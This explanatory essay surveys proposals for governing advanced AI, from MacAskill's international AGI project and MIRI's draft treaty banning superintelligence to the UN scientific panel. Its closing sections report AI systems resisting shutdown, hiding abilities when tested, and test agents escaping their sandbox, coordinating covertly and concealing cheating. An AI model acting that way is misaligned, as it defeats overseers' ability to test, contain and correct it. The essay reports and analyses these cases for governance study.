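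The other founders would also get physical means of stopping the United States from taking over. Half the computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each country would hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. These safeguards matter more than the votes, because a country with superintelligence might ignore a vote it had lost. But if one founder could use the kill switches alone, any of the nine could threaten to shut down the whole project.

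The United States would still need a reason to accept these limits. MacAskill suggests that its partners could share the cost, contribute scientists and guarantee supplies of chips. The Netherlands has particular leverage because ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that chipmakers cannot currently replace. American allies had no comparable advantage in satellites. They could do real damage now by refusing to cooperate, though the United States might respond by building its own supply chain.

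The promise to renegotiate would probably be worth less than it was in 1964. Everyone then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States' partners could expect a stronger position later. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But AGI might make the leader stronger every year, so smaller members would need to secure their most important protections at the start.

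MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later, and he excludes Taiwan as a founder to make that more likely. If China declined, the project would end competition among American companies but might worsen competition with China.

### What governments have paid for

European governments have funded the idea, mostly in its open form. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's resources for AI research as CERN does for physics, according to Reddel and Pataki's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (2024). The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* estimated that a serious attempt would cost €30–35 billion over three years.

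The Commission chose something much smaller: pilot grants of about €100 million for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* describes as a virtual institute. That is about one three-hundredth of the lower estimate for a frontier laboratory, though RAISE does not need a comparable budget because it is meant to help scientists use AI in their own research. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* reports that Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, say the EU's initiatives fall short of a real CERN for AI and want a publicly governed centre with its own treaty.

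Other programmes pay companies to build models. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, offered €125 million for a competition to create up to three European frontier laboratories (*Next Frontier AI*). These programmes might make Europe less dependent on American technology, but they would also add competitors to the race, and none of them pays for an exclusive international site.

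### Power in one place

If several developers have advanced AI, a company or country that misuses its system may face others with comparable ones. An exclusive laboratory would remove that check, and whoever controlled it might control everything else. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a de facto world government.

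MacAskill replies that the alternative may be a project controlled by one government. In a coalition, each member has reason to fear the others and to insist on safeguards. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a group of them is less likely to choose dictatorship than a single leader is. His treaty would forbid developers from making an AI loyal to a single country or person.

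This is a good argument for preferring nine governments to one. It is a weaker argument for preferring nine governments to several regulated companies, and MacAskill lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations about that comparison. The safeguards would mostly protect members from each other. Nine rich countries could agree to exploit everyone else, and countries outside would have only a promise, which they could not enforce against the owners of the world's only superintelligence.

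Brundage worries that someone inside the project, rather than a government, could take it over. He proposes that many employees know exactly who can change an AI's goals, so that they could expose leaders who lied about it. But the project would also need to keep technical secrets from spies, so its managers would have to decide which facts employees may reveal, and dishonest managers could abuse that power.

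### Theft and failure

A single laboratory would be an obvious target, and a successful thief would get the best AI in the world. But several laboratories give thieves several chances. If five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of losing a model in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. A single laboratory could be four times as likely as each company to lose a model and still be slightly safer overall.

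The comparison is less favourable to the single laboratory if it has a much more powerful system to lose. An international project would also employ people from many countries, and MacAskill accepts that this could make secrets harder to keep. Dividing the encrypted model between members would help, though someone has to assemble it to run it.

Another problem is that if the only laboratory chose an unsound method of making AI safe, there might be no competing group to notice or to offer an alternative. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, but a network would again be harder to secure.

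### Pooled resources and lost competition

MacAskill accepts that combining the best researchers and the most computers could bring dangerous AI closer. He suggests that governments fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to give the project a big enough lead to slow down later. If rivals increased their compute fivefold each year, they would take about eight months to close a threefold gap and about seventeen months to close a tenfold one.

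A lead improves safety only if the project stops to use it. Its members might keep going because they expected even larger profits from the next model, or because they did not know how far behind China was. China might also respond to the larger training runs by speeding up. MAGIC avoids the problem by starting with existing abilities and forbidding its researchers to go further without proof of safety, but a slow project is safe only if the ban on everyone else holds.

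Monopolies also tend to overcharge and innovate too little. Competitors later forced Intelsat to lower its prices, which supports this objection. But a monopoly can also do things that a market would not. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, had planned satellites that would mainly serve rich countries, where most calls were made. Intelsat chose a system that needed simpler ground stations and could reach poorer countries too.

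Both proposals would preserve some competition. MAGIC's ban would not cover most specialised AI. MacAskill's project could hire more than one company, and it could let outsiders train large models as long as those models could not automate AI research. That ability would be hard to separate from others, because a model that writes excellent software is already useful for building AI.

### Bringing in the companies

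Private companies own the leading models and almost all the specialised chips. A 2026 LessWrong post, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, argues that their chief executives have too much ego to agree to a merger, and that creating an inspectorate would be far easier. Brundage is more hopeful, and thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and governments.

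Comsat is a partial precedent. AT&T wanted to build its own satellite network, but Congress created Comsat in 1962 and divided its shares equally between communications carriers and the public. AT&T got a stake in the system without controlling it. The government could insist on this because it had two advantages that it lacks with the AI companies. It had a monopoly on the rockets, and it acted before AT&T had a network to lose.

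Governments can still offer companies contracts, larger training runs and the electricity to power them, and MacAskill would let companies buy shares in the project's profits. A company that is falling behind might accept. The leading company would have less reason to join if it expected to reach superintelligence first and keep the profits for itself. The project would not have a monopoly without the leader, so governments would probably have to forbid that company to continue alone.

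## A body to enforce a ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners want an international body to enforce a general ban on improving frontier models until people know how to proceed safely. MAGIC and MacAskill's project, by contrast, would let one organisation go on improving these models and forbid anyone else to train them.

In October 2025 researchers and public figures published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support for going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The signatories did not specify a treaty, a body to enforce it, or anyone to judge when the two conditions had been met.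 In November 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed a draft agreement of fifteen articles to supply these missing details.

They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had just published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An earlier version of the treaty appeared on the book's website. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of Congress, among others, had asked what laws would help, and admits, "We are not policy experts". MIRI's *Article III*, from the same version, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign work to the IAEA, which already existed, but an AI treaty would have to commit its members to creating an agency.

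Scher and colleagues republished their paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, still conceding that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

### Two governments first

The United States and China would start the coalition, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't restrain developers elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the ban has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions if those offers fail.

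Taiwan is an awkward case because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to stop anyone in their territory from doing so, and not to impede reasonable measures against outsiders. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a machine for this, so inspectors would rely on a second rule that treats any unauthorised work beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

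People could go on using existing systems such as ChatGPT. They could also develop specialised AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and driving cars, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
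| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for work such as safety tests and medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The upper limit is the one Hausenloy and colleagues chose for MAGIC in 2023. By 2025, frontier models exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about thirty models above 10²⁵, of which GPT-4 was the first. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they thought setting it too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low.

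The separate rule for existing models deals with those already on the internet. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they might be able to stop people from making them much more capable.

The middle band would affect many people outside the frontier companies. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a general language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, for example, would first send the coalition's technical body its code, training data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would then visit the site and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Either could refuse permission. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model behaved worryingly. A specialised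 medical model of the same size might get a presumption of approval.

### Sixteen chips

Each member would have to find and register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to list these clusters and put them in monitored facilities, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips but could still use them remotely.

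Inspectors, cameras and devices on the chips would check what the chips were doing. If the technical body could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The body would also monitor chip factories, and the coalition could limit how many AI chips they made each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving.

Scher and colleagues chose the number sixteen to fit the training limits. At half their maximum speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where reporting begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an unregistered cluster just under this size could break the lower rule fairly easily, but would have to keep it running for years to break the upper one.

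This holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. After two years it would be a ninth, so the sixteen chips could do in about 81 days what had taken them two years. After four years they would need nine days. The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

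The limit is already hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### Forbidden research

To keep the compute limits useful, the coalition would also restrict research on better ways of training general AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips or methods of making them. A division of the technical body would classify each line of work as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach, publish or host prohibited work.

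Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here partly because progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of seven on its own. Another such discovery could suddenly make the limits on compute far too high.

Each government would punish violations at home, while officials from the coalition interviewed researchers and kept track of where they worked. American and Chinese auditors might work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are essential, so intelligence agencies could watch a large share of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that an unconventional approach might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.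 The coalition would be much less likely to notice such work.

Their main legal precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on publishing ideas about machine learning would affect far more people, and somebody would almost certainly sue.

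### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others. The council could act only by consensus. It would oversee the Coalition Technical Body and appoint that body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The United States and China could each veto anything the technical body did.

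A council of two can meet quickly and does not have to persuade 190 governments, but it cannot easily act against either member. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in China, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection at short notice. The council could not approve the inspection without China's consent, and China would also have to approve the inspectors. The council would presumably need China's consent to declare that China had broken the agreement, too.

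Baruch wanted no veto over punishment, but Scher and colleagues accept one. To compensate, they would let each power run its own intelligence operation to check on everyone else, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. Each power could also act alone if it found a violation. The technical body could police most of the world, but the United States and China would have to police each other.

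### Outsiders and leavers

Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still use the internet to rent monitored chips located in member countries. If an outside country tried to build superintelligence, members could freeze its assets, ban its citizens from travelling, cut off trade or appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft also authorises sabotage and military attack as a last resort.

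A member could withdraw after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, wording taken from earlier arms treaties. During that year it would have to destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or hand them over to the coalition. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. The problem would be worse with the United States or China, since no one could force either to scrap its data centres, and a government planning to race would have little reason to give a year's warning. They mention stronger methods but leave them out of the draft. For example, each of the two powers could install switches in the other's clusters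 to shut them down permanently, or both could buy only chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These methods would work better than a promise, but each military would have to accept that its rival could turn off its computers.

### How the ban could end

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what people want, has solved a series of problems over many years and experts agree that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think all this could take decades. Five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they would not rely on five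 years being enough.

These conditions appear in the explanation, not in the articles. Under the articles, members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the agreement. Either China or the United States could therefore keep the ban in force after the rest of the world wanted to end it. The two could also privately agree to end it, whatever anyone else thought. The October statement had made public support a condition, but the draft provides no way to measure it.

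Scientists might also struggle to meet the conditions. They could test their methods on existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safety work, but the main doubt is whether methods that work on those models would also work on much more intelligent ones. Testing this would require building more capable systems, so the governments would eventually have to accept theory in place of evidence or allow capabilities to increase gradually.

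### A Narrow Path

In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI proposed a twenty-year halt in *A Narrow Path*, which sets out three phases. In the first, countries would immediately create institutions and pass laws to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. In the second, they would build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. They would concentrate on the science of building powerful AI that stays under human control only in the third phase.

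The plan grew out of earlier work by Andrea Miotti, who had also helped write the MAGIC proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which he co-wrote, contained a draft treaty for a moratorium above a set amount of compute.

ControlAI wants national laws first, then international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing. MIRI expects the two great powers to begin with diplomacy. They would promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on things like power grids, set up secure lines between officials, and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They would negotiate the ban after testing ways to check on each other. Governments would have to do less at the start under MIRI's plan, but a company could build superintelligence while the diplomats were still exchanging information. ControlAI's first phase would be safer if every leading country acted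 at once, but without a treaty each would have reason to wait for the others.

The institutions differ too. *A Narrow Path* includes an organisation called GUARD. A commenter on the forum LessWrong compared the idea to a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD raise money by selling shares and access to its AI, which would make it similar to MAGIC. The Coalition Technical Body would test models and set limits, but would have no AI of its own to sell. It would therefore have less reason to lower its standards, but also less to offer countries that gave up their research.

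A fixed term is easier to explain to voters than a list of scientific conditions, and governments may find it easier to accept, but it might end at the wrong time. If researchers solved the problem eight years into a twenty-year term, people would wait another twelve years for the benefits. If they had not solved it by the end, companies could still claim that the agreed time was up.

ControlAI has since turned to lobbying. Under its *Direct Institutional Plan*, supporters work through existing institutions such as parliaments, and the group has drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

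### The argument and its opponents

The argument for a ban has four premises:

1. Unless governments intervene, somebody will build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody will know how to control it by then, so it may well kill everyone.
3. An international body could enforce a ban until people had learned how.
4. Enforcing the ban would do less harm than the danger it removes.

If all four are true, governments should create the body now. Opponents usually deny one of them and may accept the rest.

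Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI taking over AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. They think machines might go from there to superintelligence within months or a few years. Sceptics answer that such dates are guesses. A milder complaint in the LessWrong discussion of *A Narrow Path* is that ControlAI presented company leaders as certain that superintelligence would come, when they had said "possibility" and "could arrive".

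Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is a poor reason to do nothing, since it could arrive early as well as late. Someone who is confident that it is fifty years away has a better case for waiting. Scher and colleagues reply that waiting makes a ban harder, because chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. In August 2025 they thought that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so the coalition could let people keep using them. Once models can do a large part of AI research, the coalition would have to control their use as well as their training, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

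**People will not be able to control superintelligence.** As evidence, Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into breaking their developers' rules, and that the models sometimes lie or cheat on tasks. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if machines came to outperform people at everything. Most gave a lower figure. The models' misbehaviour shows that developers cannot reliably control them now, but developers might learn to control such systems before superintelligence arrives. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend this premise.

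Some AI companies hope that AI will do the research needed to control its successors. OpenAI once had a team working on this, and Anthropic still does. Scher and colleagues object that a system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, while a stronger one would already need to be trustworthy. The plan could work if a system could be strong enough to solve the problem but still too weak to be dangerous. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and a company under pressure from rivals would find it hard to stop and check.

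Others accept much of the argument about the danger but propose less than a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes a treaty whose members would pause only when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, judged the risk unacceptable.

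Both would restrict AI development less than MIRI's ban, but they depend on researchers recognising danger as it approaches. Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so they want to stop well before that point. Whether such warning is possible seems to be the most important disagreement among people who already take the risk seriously. Better tests would strengthen the case for a conditional pause, which would be weakened in favour of MIRI's ban if a model's abilities jumped unexpectedly.

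OpenAI's leaders and Kozyulin are among those who doubt that a body could enforce the ban. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI activities from dangerous ones. They rely on the fact that AI chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, which makes large projects visible. Their argument is reasonably convincing for large projects, but much less so for small ones after several more years of progress.

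How hard the ban is to enforce also depends on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence to be. In the table in the introduction, a country that races alone scores 4, and one that keeps the agreement scores 3. Suppose that racing also carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe with a score of −*c*. Racing alone then scores 0.9 × 4 − 0.1*c* on average, which is less than 3 if *c* is greater than 6. Almost anyone would rate human extinction much lower than −6 on that scale, so a leader who believed in the 10 per cent risk would not want to cheat. If a leader privately put the risk at one in a thousand, *c* would have to be greater than 996 to remove the incentive. Scher and colleagues call the incentives to cheat illusory, and they are right if every leader shares their view of the danger, but inspectors are there in case a leader does not.

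Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban would have drawbacks but argue that the danger is worse. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that on the present course between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would threaten freedom much more. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and someone could control it well enough to use it. A person who thinks it is remote would see the surveillance as a certain harm with little benefit.

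They also argue that no government would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction from any other source. This is true, but a ban's benefit is only the part of the risk it removes. If a ban had an even chance of holding for long enough, and left the risk unchanged if it failed, it would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 5. That would still save, on average, 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive. An opponent could accept this benefit and still object that enforcement might start a war.

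### Enforcement by force

Under the draft, any member with credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence could attack the project. The member could sabotage the software, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, but except in emergencies it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. The attacker would have to announce its target, its reasons and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these rules, and the Executive Council would review each attack afterwards.

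Scher and colleagues respond to the fear of war by arguing that, with or without a treaty, a state may attack a rival it believes is about to build superintelligence. With written rules, governments would know in advance what would provoke an attack, which might deter them from starting a project. MIRI adds that the agreement would give frightened governments alternatives to attacking, including inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to withdraw. A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, compares the coalition to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

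This is a good reply if governments already fear superintelligence enough to fight over it. If most do not, the agreement could create a new reason for war. It would also commit members to tolerating attacks they might otherwise have condemned. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

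Their precedents all involve weaker countries. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, which enrich uranium, around 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If Russia stayed outside the agreement and built a large data centre, it would not have promised to tolerate an attack, and it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States or China could do the same if the other accused it of a violation and attacked.

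The evidence might also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that it no longer had. A data centre would be easier to misjudge than a weapons factory, because its appearance reveals little about its use. The council's review could not undo the damage, and an attacker with a seat on the council could presumably block a finding against itself.

Attacks can also make inspection harder. The IAEA has had trouble accounting for Iran's uranium since the strikes, and inspectors might have as much trouble accounting for a data centre's chips after an attack, because a government could move them in ordinary lorries.

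## The United Nations scientific panel and global dialogue

Since 2023, the United Nations has created two bodies for AI, a panel of scientists who report on the evidence and a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. Neither can inspect a data centre or punish anyone. In June 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in favour of an AI agency and promised to appoint advisers, whose work led to both bodies.

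### The advisers' report

Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. Its terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency.

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI decided against an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, writing that the case for one "has not been made thus far". It added that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, and that it had concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Such an agency might still be necessary, even though states' reluctance would have made it hard to create.

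The advisers also doubted that the IAEA was a good model. Its founding bargain concerned nuclear weapons, which are expensive to build and hard to hide, and they expected AI weapons to be neither.

However, they described three developments that might justify an agency later:

- the prospect that someone would develop AI that people could not control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
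- signs that superintelligence was emerging, which they did not see in the systems of 2024

The agency could then set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate the response to emergencies. OpenAI's leaders had proposed a shorter list of duties the year before.

The advisers acknowledged that AI moves so fast that any response under this plan may come too late if governments wait for a threat to emerge. They therefore proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would look out for the three developments and a scientific panel could commission research on them. But they made nobody responsible for announcing that one of the developments had occurred. Governments could argue for years about whether there is a "prospect" of uncontrollable AI, which is much less clear-cut than whether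 a training run exceeds 10²⁴ floating-point operations.

Most of the advisers' recommendations were meant to help countries that had been left out. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Besides the panel and a policy dialogue, they wanted an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for sharing data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

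### What the General Assembly created

In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up the panel and the dialogue. They then spent months negotiating the details, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called this a timely and substantive step when consensus was elusive. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), is weaker than the advisers' plan in several ways.

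| | Advisers' plan, 2024 | Resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's publications | Yearly report, quarterly digests, extra reports on new risks | Yearly report, with thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | States report them to the dialogue voluntarily | Not among the listed topics |
| Research on when to create an agency | Possible task for the panel | Not mentioned |
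| Staff | New AI office | Existing UN staff |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres had to hold an open call and recommend members for the Assembly to appoint. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

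The limit on members of each nationality makes the panel more representative of the UN's membership than of the AI industry. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but only four of the panel's forty members are from those two countries. An all-American panel would know more about frontier laboratories, but other governments would have less reason to trust its findings.

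The United States demanded a vote on the panel's members, though it had not forced one on the resolution. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

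The resolution gives the panel no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to support it from existing resources, and the Assembly encourages states, foundations and companies to donate. AI companies may therefore help fund the people who assess them, though the UN has to publish their donations.

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like the IPCC's climate reports, but the resolution does not require governments to approve them line by line. That saves time and stops governments from weakening the text. But any government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

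The panel has no power over companies. It cannot enter a laboratory, question employees or demand test results, and no state has to act on its findings. The resolution also excludes military AI from the panel's mandate, so a superintelligence built by an army would fall outside it.

The panel's function is close to that of the association I. J. Good asked for in 1970. The panel has the official standing and regular audience that Good's idea never gained, but his association would have been free to recommend whatever it liked.

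### The first assessment

The panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. The report covers many subjects besides the control of AI, including jobs, elections, children and languages (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In one example, machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

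The panel reported that no reliable methods exist for keeping highly autonomous systems under human direction. Its main concern was AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. There is no scientific guarantee that they will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel thought the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give systems more freedom to act.

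It also warned that some models can detect when someone is testing them, and might then hide a dangerous ability. That would make test results less useful to an inspectorate. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that safe models always pass the test, and that the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test and 90 per cent of them pass, the figure rises to about 9 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent chance before testing.

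The panel noted that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make loss of control more likely, because systems that may outsmart people are harder to control. This is a cautious version of Good's intelligence explosion, since the panel described a feedback loop that has started but did not claim to know where it will lead.

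The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quoted Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. This is a limited claim, because it does not indicate how likely the harm is. Still, engineers in aviation and medicine must provide evidence of safety before they sell a product. The panel pointed out that AI has no comparable system of independent testing, so the public largely depends on developers' goodwill.

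Policymakers therefore face what the panel called an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. At the launch, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (UN, 2026), a conclusion that the panel could not draw itself.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed on 6 and 7 July, alongside a yearly AI summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Shortly before the dialogue opened, Ressa told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with the technology alone and that the UN could provide the solution, and asked whether its member states would act.

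The meeting was not designed to make them. The ITU reported that delegates discussed the panel's findings in four groups of themes. Guterres drew three main lessons from the findings, about the speed of AI development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of falsehoods. Loss of control was not one of the three, although he said that nobody, including the people building the technology, could keep up with it.

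Under the resolution, the dialogue's two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary of the discussion, and governments do not have to agree on anything. Time is also short, since a five-minute speech from each of the UN's 193 members would take about sixteen hours in total, or two working days. Companies, scientists and campaigners also attend.

A second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Canadian AI institute that Bengio founded. Its co-chairs will consult governments to reach "common understandings" on what international AI governance should cover first. Even if they succeed, states will have only a non-binding list of priorities nearly two years after the resolution.

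### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, rather than waiting for its next yearly report.

While being tested on their hacking skills, the agents got out of the restricted environment that OpenAI had built for the test, reached the internet and gained access to real systems. According to the summary of the brief in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for the purpose. They concealed their attempts to cheat, and some "sacrificed" themselves to benefit the group.

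The panel used the case to distinguish mistakes from misalignment, in which a system's actions consistently serve a goal its user does not share. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the relevant passages. Making a system more competent can often reduce mistakes, but it makes misalignment worse because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Here the goal, which no developer had assigned, was to cheat on the test and hide the evidence.

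In its announcement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

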